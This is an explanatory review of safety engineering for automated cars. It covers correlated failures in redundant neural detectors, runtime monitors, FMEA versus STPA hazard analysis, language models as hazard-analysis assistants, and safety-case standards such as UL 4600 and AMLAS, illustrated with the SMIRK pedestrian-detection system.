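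Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Forty-eight programs in three programming languages passed the acceptance tests. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115, and many had the same geometrical error even though different companies' models had written them. Voting still reduced average failures per million inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group. Voting removes errors found in only one program but not those shared by most of the group.

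### How far the errors of neural networks coincide

Neural networks can also fail together because developers often train them on the same images. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares several pedestrian detectors, all trained on the same collection of street scenes. The detectors had the most trouble with people whose legs were hidden. They also missed more people who stood with their legs together, as when waiting at a crossing, or who appeared side-on, as when crossing the road.

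*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested seven detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator, counting both missed objects and false detections as errors. In the pairs discussed here, each detector was wrong on about a fifth of the objects on average, so independent errors would have coincided on about 4 per cent. Two versions of YOLO were wrong together on 15.6 per cent. FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, were wrong together on 7.1 per cent. But different designs do not guarantee fewer shared errors, since SSD and one of the YOLO versions were wrong together on 15.8 per cent.

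Different types of sensor might be expected to miss fewer of the same objects. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same recorded drives, which contained 187,544 labelled objects. The miss rates below are calculated from their counts, and the "if independent" column is the product of the two detectors' miss rates.

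| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All, 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| All, 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Pedestrians, any distance | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% |

These rates are far too high to describe a car on sale. An object counts as missed if the detector places it too far from its true position, and a car that follows objects over successive images should do better. The comparison between the last two columns is more informative. Within 10 metres, joint misses were 1.8 times as common as independence would predict. With misses this frequent, the ratio could not have exceeded about five, so it cannot be compared directly with the tenfold excess among the students' programs. Lidar found 72 per cent of the nearby objects that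 the camera missed, a valuable contribution but much smaller than the one calculated for independent detectors.

### A checker that has to see

The central objection to this approach is that a checker for perception must itself perceive. It has to determine whether the lane is clear before letting the car continue, and engineers used a network because they couldn't write rules for that task. Using a second network as the checker gives the assessor two networks to assess, while a checker that follows simple rules has to brake even for harmless objects such as cardboard boxes. This helps explain why the engineers whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed struggled to define what a monitor should measure.

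Caution quickly makes a car less useful. In Nagao and Machida's experiment with two object detectors, FCOS and SSD, one was right and the other wrong on about a quarter of the objects, so a car that stopped whenever they disagreed would hardly move.

*Certified Control* (2021) accepts that complex perception makes even a monitor hard to verify, so it proposes a monitor that only checks evidence. The main controller, which may use neural networks, has to assemble that evidence, called a certificate, to show that its action is safe. Checking the evidence is often much easier than finding it. For example, the controller could submit laser readings from the road surface ahead, and the monitor could check that they leave no gap wide enough for a person. The paper includes a formal verification for a lidar-based certificate of this kind. Such a monitor never needs to recognise a pedestrian, but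 it would still stop the car for a cardboard box, and also when the sensor is working badly and the controller can't find enough evidence.

Engineers can also limit what the car does, so that it depends less on perception. At a braking deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 5 metres to stop from 30 km/h, 20 metres from 60 km/h and 79 metres from 120 km/h, not counting reaction time. A slow car can therefore rely on detections at short range, where Cao and colleagues found far fewer joint misses. Werling and colleagues give an example in which a stopped car partly blocks the lane and the simulated risk is too high. The engineers respond by limiting how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, rather than by improving the sensors. Such limits make the system less useful, and the same team rejected a lower top speed because the system would have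 been available too rarely.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input

A third safeguard checks the input instead of the output. An out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm when an image differs too much from the training data. Pavlitska and colleagues list it as a countermeasure for networks that generalise poorly.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) measures how well such alarms flag images in which a network has missed people. Without a monitor, a YOLO network found 64.3 per cent of the people in a standard set of photographs. Three established methods of detecting unfamiliar input, adapted to reject risky images, raised this only to between 65.1 and 65.5 per cent in the images they accepted, presumably because many of the missed people were in ordinary scenes.

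The paper's own monitor, trained specifically to predict misses, did much better. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the network found 84.5 per cent of the people in the accepted images, and the share it missed fell by 56.6 per cent. On images with unusual weather, the kind of unfamiliar condition in which a car most needs a monitor, the reduction was only 15.6 per cent.

Even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is high. At SMIRK's ten images a second, it would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average. A car could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but it would then react later to real danger.

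The car also needs a safe response to an alarm. Knight and Leveson mention two older systems that had one. The slat and flap control of the Airbus A310 compared two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed too much, because the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between programs turned the signals red. A supervised car can hand control to its driver, but a robotaxi has to respond without one, and stopping in a motorway lane creates another hazard.

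### Where the approach works and where it strains

Conventional safeguards work best when the car can directly measure the quantity that separates safe from unsafe behaviour. This is true of the steering cap for lane keeping and of the voltage and temperature monitor for the battery network. In both cases an engineer can write down the limit and use established methods to verify the code that enforces it.

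Camera perception has no such limit. Radar can prevent some phantom braking by showing that nothing is ahead. Missed pedestrians are harder to guard against, because the safeguard has to detect a person the network missed.

This approach is even harder to apply when one end-to-end network drives the car. Kirchner and colleagues propose a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with a separate encoder for each sensor. If one sensor fails, the others continue to supply information, an arrangement they compare to redundant subsystems under ASIL decomposition. But the encoders feed a single shared representation, and a learned mechanism combines their signals, whereas BMW uses a short, readable voting program. In the implementation they outline, software also projects the lidar points onto the camera image before one transformer processes both. An error in the alignment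 or in that transformer could therefore corrupt the data from both sensors at once. Kirchner and colleagues present a concept without an experiment and leave verifying independence to future work.

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV product pairs an end-to-end AI stack, for complex and rare situations, with a separate perception and planning stack that the company describes as safety-certified. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*.

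This design uses a second, certified stack to check an end-to-end network, but that stack also has to perceive the road. Certification doesn't measure how often both stacks miss the same person. The certified stack may also misjudge rare situations, and so veto a good manoeuvre or approve a bad one. If it can judge them correctly, the car has less need of the end-to-end network.

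## The case for replacing FMEA with system-level hazard analysis

Engineers mostly design monitors and backup channels against hazards someone has already identified. FMEA is the usual way to look for such hazards part by part, but practitioners disagree about whether it works for complex new technology. Its main rival is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts study how the parts of a system control one another. Supporters of STPA argue that FMEA rests on too narrow an idea of how accidents happen.

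### FMEA on a pedestrian detector

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes FMEA as five steps: the analyst divides the system into components, writes down what each one is for, lists its failure modes with their causes and effects, scores the risk, and chooses countermeasures. Three rows of an FMEA for SMIRK might look like this, though the ratings are only illustrative.

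| Component | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera cable | No image | Vibration breaks the cable | Car cannot detect pedestrians | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Brake controller | Ignores a detection | Programming error | Car does not brake | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Neural network | Misses a pedestrian | ? | Car does not brake | 5 | ? | ? | ? |

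Each rating runs from 1 to 5. Severity measures how bad the effect is, occurrence measures how likely the failure is, and detectability measures how hard it is for reviews and tests to catch the cause. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number from 1 to 125, and works on the highest numbers first.

The neural network's row in an FMEA table is hard to complete. An engineer can find and remove a broken cable or a programming error, but a missed pedestrian may result from a dark coat, the hedge behind it, low sun, a dirty windscreen, too few similar training images, or several of these together. Sulaman and colleagues list the restriction to single causes as a general limitation of FMEA. The analyst could write a separate row for each combination, but ten conditions that are either present or absent make 1,024 combinations, and nobody knows whether ten conditions are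 enough.

FMEA's occurrence rating assumes that a component's failure rate doesn't depend on its surroundings. This is roughly true of a cable, but a pedestrian-detection network's failure rate depends on the scene. If the network misses one pedestrian in 200 at noon and one in five at dusk, a rating that is right for a taxi used at night will be wrong for a car used on the school run. Averaging the two rates would hide how often the network fails at dusk, which is what the analyst most needs to find.

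Detectability is no easier to rate, because tests reveal a weakness only if the test images include the conditions that expose it. To rate the chance of overlooking a weakness, the analyst would have to know which conditions the images lack, and could then add images that include them.

An accident can happen even when nothing in the car is broken. Salay and colleagues count every wrong output as a failure, which at least puts a missed pedestrian in the FMEA table. But an accident can also happen without a wrong output. SMIRK's network examines an object only after the radar has reported it. If the radar software ignores stationary objects to avoid false alarms, and somebody is standing still in the lane, the radar works as designed and the network makes no mistake because it never examines the person. An analyst who goes through the components one at a time could find nothing wrong with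 either.

### The risk priority number

FMEA's score can give a possibly fatal failure the same priority as a harmless one, whether or not the system uses neural networks. A possibly fatal failure with severity 5, occurrence 2 and detectability 2 scores 20 (5 × 2 × 2). A harmless one with severity 1, occurrence 4 and detectability 5 also scores 20 (1 × 4 × 5). Such ties are common, because the 125 possible combinations of ratings produce only 30 different scores.

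FMEA multiplies its ratings as if they were quantities, but they are only ranks. On the occurrence scale that Sulaman and colleagues use, 1 stands for a probability of 0.01 per cent and 5 for 50 per cent, so a fivefold rise in the rating represents a 5,000-fold rise in probability. In their analysis of a collision-avoidance system, an attacker impersonating a sensor scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, the lowest score in the table, while a failed warning display scored 18. Sulaman and colleagues call the product misleading in such cases.

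The detectability scale is also easy to get backwards. A high rating has to mean "hard to detect", or the product of the ratings makes no sense. Sulaman and colleagues print the scale the wrong way round, although they use it correctly in their worked example. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) also print it backwards in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. Anyone who followed either description would put the failures that tests catch most easily at the top of the list.

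A team can avoid most of this problem by dealing with every severe failure first, whatever its score, so the flaw is a good argument against relying on the score but a much weaker one against using the FMEA table.

### Leveson's argument

FMEA and fault trees treat an accident as a chain of events that starts when something fails. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, objects to this theory. She argues in *STPA Handbook* that accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between components, even when no component has failed. On this view, safety is a control problem. Designers, managers, drivers and software must each keep the system within certain limits, and an accident happens when that control is inadequate.

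*STAMP Intro* (2019) describes rental cars on a ferry that had a function, presumably against theft, that disabled them if they moved while the engine was off. The ferry's movement triggered the function, and nobody could drive the cars off at the port. The function worked as designed, so making it more reliable would not have prevented the problem. The slides therefore separate reliability from safety. They assign FMEA to failures, which may not be dangerous, and STPA to hazards, including those that arise without a failure.

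This argument only partly fits learned components. A network that mistakes a shadow for a person has not broken down, and the harm depends on how the brakes, the driver and the lorry behind respond. But in Leveson's typical accident every part does what its designers wanted, whereas a network that misses a pedestrian does not. ISO 21448 already covers both kinds of hazard, which it calls functional insufficiencies, and lets engineers choose how to look for them.

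### STPA on the same system

Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the method four steps.

The analyst first defines the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For SMIRK, the losses are deaths and injuries among pedestrians, the car's occupants and people in other vehicles. The hazards are the two that the SMIRK workshop found, a missed pedestrian and ghost braking. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint, for example that the car must not brake hard without cause.

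The second step is to diagram who controls what. The SMIRK controller commands the brakes, using information from the radar, the camera and the network about what is ahead. The driver can also brake, and has some idea of what SMIRK will do. An analyst can extend the diagram to include the developers, who decide what the network learns.

Next the analyst considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. SMIRK has only one important action, "apply full braking".

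| How the action is unsafe | Example for SMIRK |
|---|---|
| Not provided | A pedestrian is in the car's path, the driver does not react, and SMIRK does not brake |
| Provided | SMIRK brakes for a shadow while a lorry is close behind |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | SMIRK brakes when it is too late to avoid the pedestrian |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | SMIRK releases the brakes because the network loses the pedestrian for half a second, or holds the car still in a moving lane after the pedestrian has gone |

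In the last step, the analyst works out what could cause each unsafe action. SMIRK might brake too late because the network recognises people only at short range, because the radar reported the object late, or because engineers moved the software to a heavier vehicle and kept the old braking distance. The driver might fail to react because they believe SMIRK works at night. Each scenario leads to a requirement, such as holding the brakes for a set time after the last detection.

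The released brakes are the strongest argument for STPA in this example. A component table might list "network misses pedestrian" without anyone considering a miss in the middle of braking, whereas STPA explicitly prompts the analyst to consider it. But STPA doesn't explain why the network lost the pedestrian any better than FMEA did. The analysis will include the dark coat and the hedge only if somebody thinks of them.

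### What the comparisons found

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a system much like SMIRK, a forward collision avoidance system with radar, camera and automatic braking. They took its description from patents and published papers. Sulaman had applied STPA to it in an earlier study. Beer, who had long experience with FMEA, then applied FMEA using the same documents, without reading the earlier results. They estimated afterwards that both analyses had taken about the same time. Sulaman matched up the two lists of results, and Beer checked the matches.

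The STPA listed 22 hazards and the FMEA listed 21 failure modes, some of which corresponded to the same hazard. Together they covered 30 different hazards. Both methods found 11 of these, STPA alone found another 11, and FMEA alone found the remaining 8. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods deliver similar results.

Three of the 11 hazards that only STPA found were forms of ghost braking. This is a serious omission from the FMEA, but the method isn't the reason for it. Sulaman and colleagues use false activation of the brakes as their example of a failure mode when they introduce FMEA, yet Beer's table has no row for it. The STPA table makes this hazard harder to forget because it has a column for actions that are "provided" when they should not be.

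The 8 hazards that only FMEA found included an attacker who impersonates a sensor, an operating system that responds too slowly, and failures in switching between automatic and manual braking. An STPA could in principle have found all of them.

However, the counts depend on judgement. The paper lists "erroneous radar and camera" as a hazard that only FMEA found, and incorrect input from the object detection system as one that only STPA found. These look like the same hazard. Merging them would leave 29 hazards, 12 of them found by both methods. Sulaman and Beer each carried out one of the analyses, so the study cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst.

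Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, dealt with this problem better. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used FMEA, fault trees and STPA, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-warning system. The pairings rotated between groups so that each technique was used once on each system. The students had two hours of training per technique and two hours for each analysis, in which they wrote safety requirements for the software.

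| Technique | Share of requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that students produced 36 per cent more requirements with STPA than with FMEA but took 23 per cent longer, so STPA yielded only about 10 per cent more requirements per minute. The differences in the number of requirements and in time were statistically significant. The students found the three techniques in the study about equally easy to use and understand.

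Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the share of all true items that a method finds. But the three shares add up to exactly 100 per cent, so they appear to be shares of everything the students wrote down. If two groups found the same requirement, it counted twice. Nobody had a complete list of the requirements these systems needed, so the experiment shows which technique makes beginners write more, and more varied, requirements, but not which requirements they overlooked.

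Case studies have favoured STPA more strongly. According to Sulaman and colleagues, one on a Japanese cargo spacecraft reported that STPA found every cause in the official fault trees and others besides. Another, on a procedure for changing altitude over oceans, found 19 safety requirements missing from the official documents. But Sulaman and colleagues also point out that people who had invented STPA or helped develop it carried out the earlier comparisons with traditional methods. An analyst who already has the official result also has an advantage over the first analysts.

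### What STPA needs for a learned component

None of these comparisons tested how well the methods find a neural network's weaknesses. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with machine learning, most often automated cars. According to its summary table, 17 of them changed STPA or combined it with another method, such as fault trees or an extension for cyberattacks.

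Qi and colleagues found two gaps in the papers. All but two modelled only the system in operation, not its development. Modelling only operation may be enough for a brake controller, but a network's errors often come from how people collected the data or trained the model. Every paper also treated the network as a single box.

Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds the developers' work to the control diagram and divides the network into its layers. They tried it on an emergency-braking system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in a simulator and receives rewards for good ones. In DeepSTPA, designing the rewards and choosing the simulated scenarios are control actions. An analyst can apply the same four questions to them and ask, for instance, what happens if the developer provides no scenes at dusk.

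This extension is useful because it makes the choice of data part of the hazard analysis. Dividing the network into layers is less convincing, because the analyst can't call a layer's output unsafe without some idea of what the layer should have produced, and nobody has specified that. Qi and colleagues also judge the improvement mainly by whether the diagram contains more control actions, reasoning that more actions may reveal more hazards. But they compare their diagram with a published analysis of a minimal braking system, so it was almost certain to contain more actions.

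Machine-learning practitioners see similar difficulties. Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about using FMEA and STPA. The interviewees managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as unfair treatment of certain groups, and none had expertise in safety engineering. They heard a five-minute introduction to each method, illustrated with a car tyre for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed that method for about ten minutes. Their answers were first impressions and are not evidence of how well either method finds hazards in a car.

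The interviewees liked the structure of both methods. Several said that FMEA offered no systematic way to consider how people interact with the system. Many liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose. But they found it hard to divide a model into functions for FMEA, and equally hard to draw a model's control diagram for STPA. One research scientist said of large models that "the boundaries are not there anymore". Another interviewee said that for some risks nobody can tell whether the likelihood is 10 or 90 per cent, which would make FMEA's occurrence rating a guess.

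Some obstacles had little to do with either method. A product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". Interviewees wanted concrete evidence that STPA works before they put effort into it, and many already knew procedures that resembled FMEA.

### What FMEA is still good for

Most parts of an automated car fail the way FMEA assumes. Cables break, lenses get dirty and memory chips wear out, and an engineer can name the cause and often knows the rate. For these parts, an FMEA table is quick to fill in and easy to check. The battery trial by Skoglund and colleagues started from a list of such sensor failures, which worked well for the inputs to a neural network.

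Analysts can also apply FMEA to the data. *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Carter, Chan and colleagues, Journal of System Safety, 2023) proposes treating the features and sources of a dataset as the components. Each row records how a feature could be wrong or missing, how that would affect the trained model, and which hazard could result. The paper takes its examples from a computer vision checklist with 1,469 entries. Engineers would do this analysis before collecting any data, so that they gather the most safety-critical images first. They can fill any gaps in the finished dataset with synthetic images or report them to the certification authority.

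For SMIRK, this version would give the dark coat its own row, as a feature that too few training images contain. Neither the ordinary FMEA nor the ordinary STPA did this. Somebody still has to think of dark coats, although a list of 1,469 prompts should help. Combinations of conditions are still a problem, and Carter and colleagues would add probabilities only "eventually, if the data is available". Their article proposes the technique to start a discussion and doesn't test it on a finished product.

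The case for replacing FMEA completely looks weak. Sulaman and colleagues would have missed 8 of their 30 hazards if they had used only STPA, and 11 if they had used only FMEA. A company that can do both analyses gains from each. If it can do only one for the vehicle as a whole, the evidence is somewhat better for STPA, mainly because its four questions lead analysts to consider actions that are wrong even though nothing is broken.

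### Labour, judgement and missing probabilities

The most common objection to STPA is the effort it takes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes it as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, which is why companies use it mainly where lives are at stake. Analysts ask four questions about each control action. SMIRK has only one important control action, but a system with 50 would require 200 questions, and each unsafe action can have several causes. In the students' experiment, STPA took only about 20 minutes longer than FMEA, but the systems were small and the time limit was two hours.

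The results also depend on the analyst, who decides where the system ends, which controllers to draw and when to stop looking for causes. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, observed that STPA had no formal structure and that people applied it ad hoc. Fixed steps and question types have since made STPA more uniform, but the diagram still depends on judgement. Some practitioners interviewed by Rismani and colleagues could not say where they would draw the diagram's boundary. FMEA has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because the analyst can start from a parts list.

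STPA also gives no probabilities. It can show that SMIRK might release the brakes too early, but not how often. A company needs a rough estimate of that frequency to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. BMW's calculation for its traffic-jam system, for instance, requires failure rates for each part.

Supporters of STPA reply that the probabilities in traditional analyses are often unrealistic. The slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* cite the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, which were required to catch fire at most once in 10 million flight hours. Two fires occurred in the first 50,000 hours, 400 times the permitted rate. (The slide also gives the limit as one in a billion, which would make the result even worse.) The example is a good reason to distrust calculated rates that nobody can check before an accident, but it doesn't justify abandoning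 rates altogether. This is particularly true for a neural network, whose errors are frequent enough to measure, since a few hundred test images can reveal a 7 per cent miss rate.

### Language models as assistants

Since the main objection is the labour involved, several teams have tried to give some of the work to large language models. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to analyse a web application that recommends hiking trails. In a few minutes and for less than two dollars, the model suggested 1,159 hazards, which the researchers then merged into 50 with its help. Some were obvious, such as wrong information, while others surprised them, such as sending walkers into ecologically sensitive areas. They did not compare the list with one made by experts, so it is unclear what the model left out.

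*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of control action and question type. A language model must either fill each slot or explain why the question does not apply. This guarantees that the model considers every action in the diagram, but the model also draws the diagram, so actions could be missing from it. With models from five companies, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

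Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself. The hazards they found include citing a safety standard that does not exist, writing a requirement too vague to test, and sending out a report that still contains known errors. To prevent the last of these, the tool blocks export until the report passes automatic checks or an engineer overrides the block in writing.

Risk ratings are a harder task, and the best evidence on them concerns HARA. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from hazard workshops in the car industry. All concern the same malfunction, a car that drives forward when it should not, in different traffic situations. Certified engineers wrote the reference answers. Two other engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90 per cent of the ratings before discussing the rest. Nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then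 described the hazard and rated its severity, exposure and controllability.

The models scored close to the maximum on naming the people at risk but were bad at determining the ASIL, where the best score was 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare ratings the same weight as common ones. A few simple rules, such as "severity is S3 if a pedestrian is involved", scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

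Much of the models' error came from their controllability ratings. In one case, a car was already slowing down at 40 km/h and a person was crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers chose C1, which gave ASIL B, and the model chose C3, which gave ASIL D. That error was on the cautious side, but underrating the hazard became far more common when Wu and colleagues told the models to write out their reasoning first. The share of ASIL A to C cases that the models rated as QM rose from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent.

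Wu and colleagues conclude that language models are better suited to exploring hazards than to rating risk, but even the exploration results are mixed. When another language model judged how well the descriptions matched the engineers' chain of cause and effect, no model scored above 0.2 out of 1. Problems with the reference answers may partly explain the low scores. In one published example, the engineers' answer mentions a downhill road that is not in the scenario printed with it. Newer models may well do better, and results from a single malfunction are weak evidence of how any model would analyse a pedestrian detector.

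An engineer who checks every line of a model's draft analysis can correct wrong ratings, but missing hazards are harder to notice. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, warns that the draft narrows what the engineer looks for. The draft sets the categories, checking it uses up the time for independent thought, and engineers start to doubt hazards the model did not list. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule.

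Siddique puts this into a formula. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards and a model finds 65 per cent. If the engineer searched the remaining 35 per cent as well as usual, the two together would find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85, or about 95 per cent. Siddique assumes that the four effects reduce the engineer's ability to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about a tenth, of its usual level. The total is then 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 × 0.10, or about 68 per cent, which is less than the 85 per cent the engineer would find alone.

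Siddique acknowledges that these factors are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in safety work. The proposed remedy is for the engineer to finish an analysis before asking the model for gaps, which raises the formula's total to 90 per cent. But that calculation leaves out the shortened schedule. With the same cut in time, the total would be about 67 per cent, no better than checking the model's draft. By this arithmetic, keeping enough time for the engineers matters at least as much as having them do their analysis before they consult the model.

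Some evidence supports the general worry. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities. Siddique also cites a study in which about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed for STPA needed correction by an expert. Researchers could test whether an AI draft makes safety engineers overlook hazards by giving one group the draft and another a blank page, then comparing what each group finds.

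## The case for judging each product by its own safety argument

A hazard analysis lists what could go wrong, and the company still has to show that its car deals with each hazard. Under ISO 26262 it does this largely by documenting that its engineers followed the prescribed steps, which is weak evidence about a neural network. Supporters of safety cases therefore want the company to argue that its particular product is safe, using evidence about that product, and an assessor to judge the argument. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) add in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that end-to-end driving systems have too few validated standards for a company to rely on compliance alone.

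### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

A claim in a safety case is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the network misses at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres". The evidence might be a test in which the network missed 3 per cent. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Here it would have to include why the test images resemble the scenes the car will encounter on the road. This step is easy to leave out because 3 per cent is so clearly below the 7 per cent limit.

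A safety argument supports a large claim with smaller ones. "The car is acceptably safe for pedestrians" might divide into claims about the network, the radar and the brakes, each of which divides again until a test report or an analysis can support it directly. Engineers often draw these claims as a tree, using a set of symbols called Goal Structuring Notation. The tree helps people spot claims without support. It helps less with poor evidence because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the notation offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. They also note that some teams draw the tree to document decisions they have already made.

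### What UL 4600 requires

Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600, 2020) applies this approach to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case that covers essentially everything relevant to safety, but it prescribes no design process and hardly any techniques. Where ISO 26262 requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), UL 4600 requires a log of hazards, and any reasonable way of finding them can be acceptable. "We're not standardizing the product," said Phil Koopman of Edge Case Research, which helped produce the standard, in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

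The assessor checks whether the argument is reasonably complete and well formed. Long lists of prompts remind the developers of topics they might forget. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives a perception example from the draft the committee voted on. A company that claims acceptable perception has to report at least how often the system misses objects and how often it detects ones that aren't there. The draft leaves the test method to the company.

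UL 4600 leaves a great deal to the people who write the safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes that they even define what "safe" means, so two companies could presumably conform to the standard while accepting different risks. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) adds that the standard contains no process or requirements for constructing the argument. The standard's third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes its own requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

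The assessor must be independent of the developers but can work for the same company, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors. The assessor mainly audits completeness and traceability, while experts within the development team judge the technical content. The company doesn't have to publish any of this. An outsider who learns that a car conforms to UL 4600 therefore knows that it has a complete safety argument, but can't tell whether the argument is good.

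Teams can use UL 4600 with ISO 26262 rather than in place of it. The same guide describes UL 4600 as an umbrella for other standards, with most teams expected to use ISO 26262 or an American military standard under it. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise uses UL 4600 for the overall safety case, alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires a safety argument, but only for the AI system.

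### The six stages of AMLAS

A team writing a safety argument for a neural network can follow AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template argument with its own claims and evidence.

| Stage | What the team must deliver | Example |
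|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The safety requirements that the learned component has to meet, whatever technology it uses | Identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, checked by experts or in simulation | Find people with at least 93 per cent accuracy, in any pose |
| 3. Data | Requirements for the data and a justification of them, three datasets, a log of how the team produced them, and the results of checking them | Include images from all times of day |
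| 4. Learning | The trained model, a log of design decisions and the results of internal tests | Record why the team chose a certain confidence threshold |
| 5. Verification | Results of independent tests or proofs for every requirement, and a log of how the team obtained them | Measure how much blur on the lens the network tolerates |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the whole system, and a log of expected errors so that the system can respond to them | Ignore a brief loss of a pedestrian whom the system has already seen |

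The developers train the network on one dataset and test it on a second. They never see the third, the verification data. If they did, they could adjust the network to handle those particular images without fixing the general weakness. The verification team should look for difficult cases instead of typical ones, since its job is to find where the network fails. A failure at any stage can send the project back to an earlier one.

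AMLAS mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before release. It also takes the acceptable level of risk as given. The template for the first stage explicitly includes the assumption that the component's safety requirements are correct, which the safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify. If a 7 per cent miss rate is too high for a pedestrian detector, a team can complete all six stages without finding out.

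### SMIRK's road and its images

Borg and colleagues took SMIRK's pedestrian detector through all six stages and published the safety case with the software and the images. They believe nobody outside York had applied the whole method before.

The driving conditions were made as easy as possible so that the work could be finished. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

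The team wrote 20 requirements for the data, under the four headings that AMLAS prescribes. To be relevant, the images must show the road from the position of the car's camera. To be complete, they must include every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain, people at distances from 10 to 100 metres, and people partly out of view. The balance requirements concern age and gender. For accuracy, the box around a person may be at most 10 per cent larger than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

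A simulator makes most of this easy, since a script can put a person anywhere and record exactly which pixels belong to them. The team generated 4,928 scenarios with people and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. But it had only eight human figures, and it gave each dataset different ones so that the test images wouldn't resemble the training images too closely. The network therefore learned to recognize pedestrians from only three figures: a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business-casual clothes. A businesswoman, a child and a construction worker appeared only in the verification data.

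SMIRK's development data contained no children and no construction workers. Leaving them out was a sensible precaution against data leakage, but it conflicts with the requirement for completeness, because Hawkins and colleagues want each dataset to meet the data requirements.

### The safety cage

The network sometimes classified a cone or a pyramid as a person. To prevent ghost braking, the team added a "safety cage", an out-of-distribution detector that rejects unfamiliar objects. Its main part is an autoencoder, a second neural network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar objects much less accurately than familiar ones, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the object is unfamiliar. Simple rules also discard impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.

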